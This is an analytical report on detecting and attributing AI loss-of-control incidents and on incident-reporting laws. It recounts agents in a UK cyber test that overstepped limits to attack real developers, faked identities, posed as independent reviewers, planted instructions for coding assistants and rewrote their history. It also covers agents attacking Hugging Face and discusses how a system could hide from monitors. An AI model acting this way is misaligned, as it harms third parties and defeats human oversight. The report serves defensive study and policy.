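The products add up to 0.024, so the probability of the cyber-led explanation rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent (0.004 ÷ 0.024). A second independent sign with the same probabilities raises it to about 80 percent. The probability of the persuasion-led explanation rises after the first sign, then falls below its starting value after the second. The sign is twice as likely under persuasion as under ordinary causes, but it is so much more likely under the cyber-led explanation that the second sign makes persuasion less probable overall.

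The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and also on the starting estimates. If ordinary causes produced the sign 4 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, two signs would raise the probability of the cyber-led explanation to only 50 percent. If each route instead started at 0.1 percent and the false-alarm rate stayed at 2 percent, two signs would raise it to about 29 percent. An analyst who reports "80 percent" should also report the false-alarm rate and starting estimates behind it.

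### Why two alerts from one source count as one

The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent under each explanation, meaning that the first makes the second neither more nor less likely. Alerts from the same source usually are not independent. If both alerts come from one faulty log, for example, the second adds no evidence, and the probability of the cyber-led explanation stays at 17 percent.

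Many real cases are in between. Two tools might use different records but both react to the same software update. Suppose that after the first alert, the second follows 70 percent of the time if the cyber-led explanation is true and 50 percent of the time if any other explanation is. The second alert then raises the probability of the cyber-led explanation from 17 percent to only about 22 percent. Asking whether one mistake could have caused both alerts is a useful check. For unexplained copies of a model, a separate power meter would be a better second source than another tool that reads the server's own logs.

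The same problem affects published evidence. In August 2026, Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) all reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. They count as one source for these figures, because they all took them from the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project.

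### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test

The best documented case of overlapping signs comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers tests in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all between 25 and 28 July.

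Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Secondary accounts differ, with the Institute for Security and Technology attributing 15 of 17 actions to Mythos 5. The 19 actions are far from independent because most came from one agent following a single plan.

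That agent worked for 34.5 hours. As Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test*, it searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise and happened to find two real, unrelated developers. It wrongly concluded that a computer in the exercise would download their software, so it set out to get malicious code into their project. Each event that outsiders saw had a more familiar explanation.

| What the agent did | Who could see it | What they would probably infer |
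|---|---|---|
| Offered a bug fix from a new account | The project's maintainer | Ordinary: a helpful stranger |
| Hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report | Anyone who read the page's source text | Ordinary crime or the cyber-led route |
| Sent emails and files under invented names | The developers | Ordinary crime: phishing |
| Denied that the fix contained malware | Readers of the public discussion | An honest dispute, or a criminal lying |
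| Praised the fix from a second account | The same readers | A second opinion, or covert persuasion |
| Edited its posts and rewrote the code's history | The same readers, if they compared versions | A person covering their tracks |
| Sent data out through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from | AISI's security staff | An intruder, or a test agent out of bounds |

Of these observers, only AISI had a strong reason to suspect an AI agent, because it knew it was running agents trained to hack. Outsiders had a well-known precedent for suspecting people instead. In 2022, several accounts that nobody has traced to real people pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, to share control of it. The contributor who gained that control hid a back door in the software in 2024.

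A student at the University of Texas at Dallas spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he did not realize he was arguing with AI agents, and began to doubt his own conclusion when both accounts contradicted him. Willison (2026) quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it decided to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Treating the two accounts as separate reviewers would have meant counting one source twice. The student settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment, which gave him evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

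Observers would probably have mistaken the agents in some other runs for a criminal gang, because several of them used one GitHub account. One agent had left the account's key on a public page, where agents in separate runs found it and took over the account. They used a shared repository as a message board. GitHub later suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human.

The agent had used persuasion to carry out a cyberattack, but AISI concluded from the transcripts that it was doing both to complete its exercise. In the two most serious runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the intended way in seem forbidden, though agents in some other runs overstepped even with the information they needed. It is uncertain whether the agent knew its targets were real. Digital Health Insights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) reports that at one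 point the agent concluded it was probably on the real internet and carried on, but AISI saw only summaries of its reasoning.

### An explanation missing from the list

None of the four explanations fits the British case well. The agent was not seeking power, and calling it an ordinary cause would group it with a careless employee. Analysts should add a fifth explanation, an agent that exceeds its limits to complete a task. After the summer of 2026, such an agent seems a more likely cause of an unexplained intrusion than an AI system seeking power.

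Adding overreach by an agent to the list of explanations changes the earlier calculation considerably. Suppose the starting probabilities are 5 percent for overreach, 92 percent for ordinary causes and 1 percent for each route, and that overreach produces the sign 40 percent of the time, as the cyber-led route does. After one sign, the probability of the cyber-led route is only 9 percent, while that of overreach is 47 percent. After two signs, they are 16 and 80 percent. An analyst who left overreach off the list would have assigned that 80 percent to the cyber-led route.

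However many more signs of the same kind appeared, overreach would stay five times as likely as the cyber-led route. Analysts would need a sign that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as an agent that keeps running after its task has ended or collects access it does not need. The agent in the British test kept trying until it ran out of tokens, but that persistence fits its task.

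Testers can measure how often agents overreach. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it had missed. Since AISI also knows how many runs were uneventful, it could calculate a rate for its own tests, though not for ordinary use.

The calculation assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but a system might combine routes, for example by stealing computing power and then using it to design a weapon. If analysts see strong signs of two routes, and those signs seem to share a source, such as one payment account, they should treat the combination as a separate explanation instead of only weighing one route against the other.

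### Counting incidents without choosing a route

Some monitoring checks for AI systems that deceive people or ignore their limits, whatever they are trying to achieve. It can affect how likely all three routes seem before a particular sign appears, but it cannot tell them apart. If the analyst in the first example raised the probability of each route from 1 to 2 percent because of such monitoring, a single sign would take the cyber-led explanation to 29 percent instead of 17.

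*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is the largest public effort of this kind. It counts cases of scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) and related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, in users' complaints about their own AI systems. The team, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected X posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI and a problem and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation.

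| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The last step merges posts that describe the same event so that one source doesn't appear twice. The researchers checked 14 viral cases by hand.

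Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest passing mark, and none scored 9. The only one to score 8 resembles the British case. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, rejected an agent's code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In a smaller incident, an agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting.

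Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. The rise in incidents is therefore too large to be explained by more people talking about bad behaviour, but it could still have causes other than a change in the models. More people were using agents by March, and an agent that deletes files leaves clearer evidence for a screenshot than a chatbot that gives a strange answer.

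The scoring is also less certain than it looks. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 52 posts, and it agreed with two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But it later passed only about one in 200 of the posts it scored. If it wrongly passed 0.25 percent of the posts that should have failed, about 450 of the 895 passes would be errors, and a test on 52 posts is much too small to rule that out. A steady error rate would not by itself explain the 4.9-fold rise, but the possible errors make the total of 698 uncertain.

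The Loss of Control Observatory continues this work with funding from AISI. By late August it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. The News International called July's count of "more than 300" a record, but it is close to the 319 that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found in the 32 days to 12 March. If July's count was almost double June's, June probably had 150 to 200. Unless the method changed, the monthly count fell by about half after March and then rose again, rather than growing steadily.

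### Who posts about a misbehaving agent

An incident enters these counts only if somebody notices it, recognizes it as odd, is free to share it and posts it on X. Software developers wrote most of the posts in 2026, so the data cover coding agents much better than companion chatbots or AI in hospitals. Employees bound by confidentiality stay silent. News coverage, such as that of the attack on Hugging Face, which became public in July, could also make people more likely to post.

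The counts also lack a denominator, the total number of conversations and agent runs. If agent use grew 2.2-fold and users became 2.2 times as likely to post about a bad experience, reported incidents would rise about 4.8-fold with no change in how often agents misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot track such changes reliably. They compare it to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report reactions to medicines. A sudden rise in those reports is a reason to investigate a drug, but it does not measure the risk of taking the drug.

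These selection effects matter most for the threats that people worry about most. Users can post about a chatbot's lies only if they notice them, and somebody won over by a persuasion-led system might post in its defence. A system working on a weapon through its own front company would have no user to complain about it. The Observatory is therefore likely to find clumsy misbehaviour first, and its count could fall either because models misbehave less or because they hide it better.

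### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* examines fewer cases more closely. By June 2026 it listed 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review.

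METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports and three from OpenAI. This difference mostly reflects which company publishes details, so it would be wrong to rank the companies by these numbers. METR also selected its own 18 cases from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating because it found them interesting.

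None of the 44 agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging about the known incidents but weaker evidence about agents in general, because an agent that had erased its logs would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld more severe cases. The British agent later rewrote its public posts and code history, but AISI still had the transcripts and could reconstruct what it had done by reviewing all 212,840 messages from the 122 runs.

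## Which signs can be measured today and which come too late

An analyst can identify the right route and still be too late to do anything about it. The warning margin shows whether there is enough time:

warning margin = lead time − (time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act)

Lead time is the time from the first observable sign to the harm, or to the point after which nobody can prevent it. If people need longer than that to respond, the warning comes too late to prevent the harm, though it may help to limit what follows.

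A sign can be accurate and still come too late to prevent an attack. If doctors in ten cities find the same engineered virus in patients who have never been near a laboratory, that is strong evidence of an attack, but the virus was released weeks earlier. An unusual order for laboratory equipment is much weaker evidence, but it may come early enough for someone to stop the project.

A sign's margin also depends on the response. Cutting off a network connection takes minutes, while developing a vaccine takes months. Some responses work no matter who is responsible, so the time needed to find that out doesn't reduce the margin.

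### Three calculations

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about four days in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the discovery of who was responsible to 20 July, eleven days after the first recorded action. For any response that depended on knowing the culprit, the margin was negative even before anyone decided or acted:

4 − 11 = −7 days

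Hugging Face discovered the attack too late. It didn't need to know who was responsible to cut off the agents' access, but by the time it cut them off, they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. OpenAI, the developer, had a usable warning of the same attack. Its alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents first took data from a production server, so stopping the tests within a day would have left about 13 days to spare.

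The second calculation uses invented figures. Suppose an AI system starts shifting opinion by half a point a month just after a yearly survey, and an election takes place 18 months later. The next survey comes after 12 months. Publishing the results takes two months, ruling out ordinary causes takes three, and agreeing on a response and carrying it out takes another three:

18 − (12 + 2 + 3 + 3) = −2 months

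Even this assumes that the survey detects the shift. With 1,000 respondents each time, it would miss a 6-point change about one time in four. Monthly polls of the same size would probably reveal the drift after about nine months. If pollsters published within two weeks, the margin would rise to 2.5 months, but opinion would have moved almost 8 points before the response was complete. Testing the model directly would take weeks and also show which model was responsible.

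The third calculation, also invented, concerns an outbreak that investigators find after it has begun to spread. Suppose an attacker infects ten people, infections double every four days, and health officials can contain the outbreak by isolating patients until it reaches 1,000 infections. That takes about 27 days. A wastewater programme collects a sample containing the virus when 100 people are infected, after about 13 days. Sequencing takes a week, and so does organizing the isolation of patients:

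27 − (13 + 7 + 7) = 0 days

Officials would finish organizing just as the outbreak grew too large to contain. Cutting the sequencing time to three days would give them four days to spare. Both results are optimistic because they assume detection at 100 infections, which may be unaffordable for a respiratory virus in a large city.

A vaccine would come much later. The 100 Days Mission is an international goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), from the vaccine-funding coalition CEPI, presents the mission's capabilities as a defence against engineered pathogens too. If nothing slowed the outbreak in the example, it would double 25 times in 100 days, and 100 infections would become more than 3 billion. A vaccine on that schedule could save many people, but other measures would have to hold back the outbreak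 until it was ready.

### The main signs compared

The table applies the same reasoning to the main signs on all three routes. Every entry in the last column is an estimate, as are the delays marked "est." The margins assume that somebody acts on the warning.

| Sign | Measured now? | By what | Typical delay | Usual false cause | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts pushing one message | Partly | Platform records, similarity scores | Weeks to months (est.) | Campaigns, fan clubs | Uncertain |
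| A model that pushes test users towards one view | Occasionally | Randomized conversations | Weeks (est.) | A side effect of training | Probably positive |
| A slow national shift in opinion | Yes | Polls | 9 to 14 months (est.) | News, genuine debate | Uncertain |
| A campaign to keep one model in service | Occasionally | Studies of public posts | Months (est.) | Fond customers | Uncertain |
| A settled political majority | Yes | Elections, polls | Days (est.) | Ordinary politics | Negative |
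| A test agent on the internet without permission | At some developers | Agent logs, network alerts | Up to three months in 2026 | A configuration mistake | Probably positive if monitored live |
| A break-in at an outside organization | Yes | Security software | 14 days (median) | Human criminals | Probably negative |
| Model weights leaving a developer | Partly | Checks on outgoing traffic | Minutes to hours (est.) | An approved transfer | Uncertain |
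| Unexplained use of compute | Partly | Server logs, bills, power meters | Hours to a month (est.) | Mining thieves, poor records | Uncertain |
| An order for dangerous DNA | At sellers that screen | Software, then a reviewer | Days (est.) | Legitimate research | Probably positive |
| Equipment that doesn't suit the buyer | Partly | Sellers, licensing officials | Months to years | A reseller | Uncertain |
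| Weapons work inside a laboratory | Rarely | Staff, inspectors | Unknown | Lawful research | Uncertain |
| An unknown virus in wastewater | At some sites | Genetic sequencing | 7 to 14 days | Vaccine research | Negative for the release, uncertain for the spread |
| Mass infection | Yes | Hospitals | Weeks (est.) | A natural outbreak | Negative |

The median for break-ins comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers intrusions investigated in 2025. The median was up from 11 days the year before. OpenAI's agents took over several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than a day, so a victim that took the typical time to detect a break-in would notice a similar attack too late to stop it.

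Whoever first sees a sign with a positive margin also controls the next step. A developer can stop its own test or postpone a model's release, and a DNA company can hold an order, without first having to find a culprit. The easiest signs to measure are often the least useful for prevention. Hospitals count patients and election officials count votes carefully, but only after the infection or persuasion has happened.

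### Slow sensors and late events

Investment can shorten a delay that comes from how a sign is measured. Pollsters can ask the same questions every month instead of every year, laboratories can sequence samples faster, and cloud customers can set up daily spending alerts instead of waiting for a bill. Anthropic's three-month delay in finding its earliest breach was also of this kind, because the evidence was already in the company's records.

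Some signs will always come too late, however much is invested in measuring them. Mass infection is one, because people have to be infected first. A settled political majority is another, because by the time it exists, the persuasion has worked, and the people it persuaded may defend the result as their own choice. Copied weights are also a late sign once they have reached a machine that the developer doesn't control. For all three, analysts need an earlier sign, such as the DNA order that comes before the infection.

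Some signs are hard to measure and also come too late. With larger samples, researchers can detect a slow shift in opinion sooner, but not when it has hardly begun.

Research on outbreak detection also shows the limits of faster sensors. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modelled three ways of finding an unknown disease in a setting resembling a deployed military force. One system began sequencing after patients reported symptoms, another began after wearable devices registered physiological changes, and the third sampled the environment continuously. For a disease like the original form of Covid-19, environmental sampling was fastest and wearables came second. Their advantage over waiting for symptoms shrank when the disease spread easily, when few infections were asymptomatic, or when the latent period (the time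 between infection and becoming infectious) was short.

An attacker who chose a fast-spreading disease would reduce the value of the better sensors. This result comes from a model with many assumptions, and Demarsh and colleagues recommend a small real deployment to check its estimates of cost and performance.

### A system that hides

The table assumes that the threat does nothing to avoid detection. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, among others, have published their lists of indicators, and developers train models on text from the internet, so a capable system's training data could include these lists. The system could then keep each measure just below the alarm threshold, or wait until it was too strong for detection to matter. Besides behaving differently in tests, models can already conceal their reasoning from the tools researchers use to inspect it, according to evidence that Tkeshelashvili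 and colleagues cite.

According to Mandiant, criminal groups in 2025 sought immediate impact, while sophisticated spies tried to stay in networks as long as possible by using unmonitored devices and the network's built-in functions. A misaligned AI system trying to accumulate compute would have reason to behave like the spies, so a median length of stay that includes criminal groups probably understates how long such a system could remain.

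Hiding can slow an AI system down, however. Suppose an audit would detect 2,000 missing accelerators but not 500, and the system needs 60,000 accelerator-days of computing. It could finish in 30 days with 2,000 accelerators but would need 120 days with 500. Using only 500 to avoid detection would give defenders 90 more days, which would help if they were also monitoring something else, such as outgoing traffic.

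Waiting is risky for the system too, because its developer may replace it, as OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. But waiting could help the system if people came to trust it and gave it more access. *Signals in the Noise* reports that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to delegate.

Defenders can make it harder for an AI system to hide by closing off the methods that are hardest to detect. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes work at RAND on security measures that rely on physical and mathematical limits. These measures would push even a superintelligent system towards methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people, any of whom could report it.

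Defenders can also look for concealment by comparing what an agent tells its operators with what it did. *Signals in the Noise* rates this comparison high in value and medium in feasibility. The comparison requires activity logs that the agent cannot alter.

The 2026 cases give some support to the view that early systems will be careless. OpenAI's agents left many messages on their unsanctioned board, and the agent in the British cyber test misled outsiders but not the testers who had its transcripts.

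These agents were trying to complete tests, though, and a system trying to gain power would have more reason to hide from its developer. The known cases also exclude any agent that hid successfully. The evidence a careless agent leaves behind helps only if somebody reads it, and OpenAI did not read it in time. The cases are therefore mainly a reason to build monitors now, while mistakes are common.

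### What silence shows

The absence of a sign lowers the probability of a threat only if the sign would probably have appeared, and somebody would have seen it, had the threat been real. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds after silence = odds before × P(no sign, if there is a threat) ÷ P(no sign, if there is no threat)

Suppose the probability of a threat starts at 1 percent, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless cases.

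| Chance that the detector would catch a real threat | Probability of a threat after silence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

When the best detector finds nothing, the threat becomes about 20 times less probable, but the same result from the worst detector hardly changes the probability. A DNA company that catches 90 percent of realistic test orders can learn something from a year without a suspicious order, though only about its own customers, while a company that doesn't screen learns nothing. Two ordinary polls would usually miss a 2-point shift in opinion, so finding no change between them barely lowers the probability that a campaign has caused a shift of that size.

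Concealment further weakens the evidence a detector provides when it raises no alarm. Suppose the initial probability of a threat is 1 percent, and half of all threatening systems are careless while the other half hide well. If the detector catches 95 percent of the careless systems but only 5 percent of those that hide well, its silence lowers the probability of a threat to 0.5 percent. Any remaining threat then has a 95 percent chance of coming from a system that hides well. More silence from the same detector would hardly lower the probability further, because the detector would keep missing the same systems.

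Statistics on human intruders cannot supply the catch rate for this calculation. Mandiant reports that, of the intrusions discovered in 2025, organizations first found evidence of 52 percent themselves, learned of 34 percent from an outside party, and heard about 14 percent from the attacker. These figures don't show how many intrusions remained hidden. Ransomware gangs also reveal themselves when they demand payment, which an AI system trying to stay hidden would not do.

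A lack of alerts is also no evidence of safety if the detector has stopped working or an intruder has used stolen credentials to suppress its alerts. Regular harmless tests would at least show whether the detector still works. Even after a successful shutdown, a lack of alerts may be misleading. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices and return when people relax their precautions.

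### What exercises found about response times

In several exercises, working out who was responsible delayed the players. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, where the culprit stayed unknown for a game week, players wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Smith and colleagues report that players thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out. Players also doubted that anyone could shut down the riskiest robots and control systems separately from the rest. When they feared further attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive measures, so slow attribution could worsen their decisions as well as delay them.

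Players had similar trouble with persuasion. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploited Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and the campaign escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players could not easily tell protest from foreign influence, and they struggled to make decisions in time to be useful.

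*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic. Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. Surveillance would help limit such a pandemic, but monitoring purchases and laboratory work offers a better chance of preventing a deliberate attack.

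*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed beforehand when such attacks would become a national crisis, so the officials lost time debating what they were facing before they reached the question of attribution. They had to rely on what the model's developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

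The threshold is missing outside the exercises too. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Slow detection may therefore make the response longer and harder, so the four delays in the formula can affect one another.

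None of these exercises measured how long a real response would take. The Infinite Potential games last two hours, and the designers of the cyber scenario chose its week-long delay before attribution. The games are therefore better evidence of where officials get stuck than of how much time they would lose. Companies also hold exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said teams "discuss and work through" possible scenarios. Discussion alone wouldn't reveal how long a shutdown takes or whether it works, and the same article mentions a kill switch that failed to stop an agent at a start-up. A timed, unannounced weekend drill on a harmless test agent would measure how long a shutdown actually takes.

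Officials can respond faster if they decide in advance what to do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading in a stock market crash, for accidents such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them. For a system that deliberately resists control, it recommends planned, escalating measures that people authorize one at a time, because the system would adapt to the response. But someone must first work out which kind of incident is under way, and the more dangerous kind gets the slower response. Less disruptive first steps, such as isolating a suspect data centre, could be automatic in both cases. Shutting down a power grid would still need human authorization, but the paper argues that officials would authorize drastic measures more readily if food, medicine and backup power were prepared for the disruption.

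## Who watches for each sign, and what nobody watches

Private companies hold most of the records in which warning signs first appear. Whether a company has to share those records depends on the country, the industry and, very often, whether anyone has been hurt yet.

| Sign | Who holds the data | Duty to report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that deceives its developer | The developer | California: 15 days; New York from January 2027: 72 hours | A state office |
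| Model weights copied out | The developer | EU code of practice: 5 days; California: only if someone is hurt | The EU's AI Office; a state office |
| A break-in | The victim | Varies by country and industry, often 72 hours or less | Usually a national cyber agency |
| Unexplained use of compute | Cloud providers and their customers | None, unless it is part of a break-in | Nobody |
| Linked accounts pushing one message | Social platforms | None for a single campaign | Nobody, though the EU gets yearly risk assessments |
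| A shift in opinion | Pollsters | None | Whoever reads the poll |
| Payments that don't fit the customer | Banks | US: usually 30 days | The Treasury's financial crime unit |
| An order for dangerous DNA | Synthesis companies | US, under a policy still being phased in: flagged orders | Federal authorities such as the FBI |
| A listed pathogen lost or stolen | Registered laboratories | US: immediately | The health or agriculture department |
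| An unusual outbreak | Doctors and health agencies | Governments: 24 hours after assessing it | The World Health Organization |

Reporting duties are clearest when the sign also points to a familiar crime or disease. Even then, a report may be overlooked. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, and one about an AI system's front company would look much like the rest.

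### What AI laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or injury
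- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit deception

A catastrophic risk is the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception is therefore the only incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. If a model copied its weights onto a stranger's server and nobody was injured, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company.

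The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps with weapons of mass harm, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades human control. Missing compute doesn't qualify by itself. Nor does any shift in public opinion, so a model that won over millions of voters with lawful arguments would fall outside the definition unless it had also evaded human control.

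OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that the law didn't require a report on the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents got around the company's network controls and used an unapproved message board, but evading a control doesn't necessarily mean deceiving the people who run it. Outsiders can't check what the company decided, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

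The deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were responsible and told the public on 21 July, before either a 72-hour limit (23 July) or a 15-day limit (4 August) would have expired. Most of the delay came before 20 July, when OpenAI had the evidence but had not recognized it. A deadline that starts at discovery also would not have shortened the three months Anthropic took to find its earliest breach.

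New York's RAISE Act partly fixes this. The text published by the New York State Senate uses the same four definitions as California, but its 72-hour reporting period can start once the developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that ignored plain evidence could therefore miss the deadline before concluding that anything was wrong. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

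*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that California protects whistleblowers at AI companies while New York's act does not. This protection matters because an employee may be the only person who both sees a warning sign and wants to report it. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York caps them at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws impose extra duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that threshold.

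Both laws apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the smaller Qwen model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration, would need more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is far more text than developers are known to use, so a developer may have no duty to report incidents even if its small model can copy itself.

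The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. They include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, from two days for infrastructure disruption to 15 days for most other harms. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, even if nobody is injured. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the act still applies to the company.

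The code also requires developers that sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of weapons, cyber-offence and loss of control. But they must report a shift in opinion as an incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

### Cyber rules and the victim's report

Most cyber-incident rules require the victim to report the incident, not the company whose AI agent broke in. In the United States, listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. A 2022 law called CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements start only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency had postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

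| Rule | Would an opinion shift count? | Would missing compute count? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York AI laws | No | Only if the model deceived its developer, or serious harm followed |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Only if it led to a listed harm | Only as part of a serious breach or harm |
| CIRCIA | No | Possibly, if an intruder took it and the effect was substantial |
| US rules for listed companies | No | Only if an intruder took enough to matter to investors |

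Victims can report only the break-ins they notice. India's cyber agency, CERT-In, requires organizations to report an incident within six hours of noticing it, one of the shortest deadlines anywhere. The rule didn't help in 2026, when AI models reached Indian systems whose owners apparently noticed nothing until an AI company came forward.

Victims and developers may also report to different places. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized its models were responsible. The FBI therefore had the victim's half of the evidence and OpenAI had the rest. The article also reports that the agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victims. It allows California to pass reports to state and federal agencies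 but does not provide for warning a cloud provider or DNA company that might hold related evidence.

The public will learn even less. California must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later. These summaries could help analysts estimate base rates if they included the number of uneventful runs, but neither law requires developers to report it.

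### Proposals in Congress

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

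The bill could remove some warnings as well as add others. Its original text would bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In November, the bill's co-author Lori Trahan presented a redraft that would let more protective state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the redraft would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not agreed to it.

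Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report the loss of control over an autonomous agent or the failure of a critical safeguard, which would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department and registered outside evaluators would report imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The evaluators' duty is useful because it doesn't rely on developers to report themselves. But the bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, and Anthropic would be subject to the rules it is helping to write.

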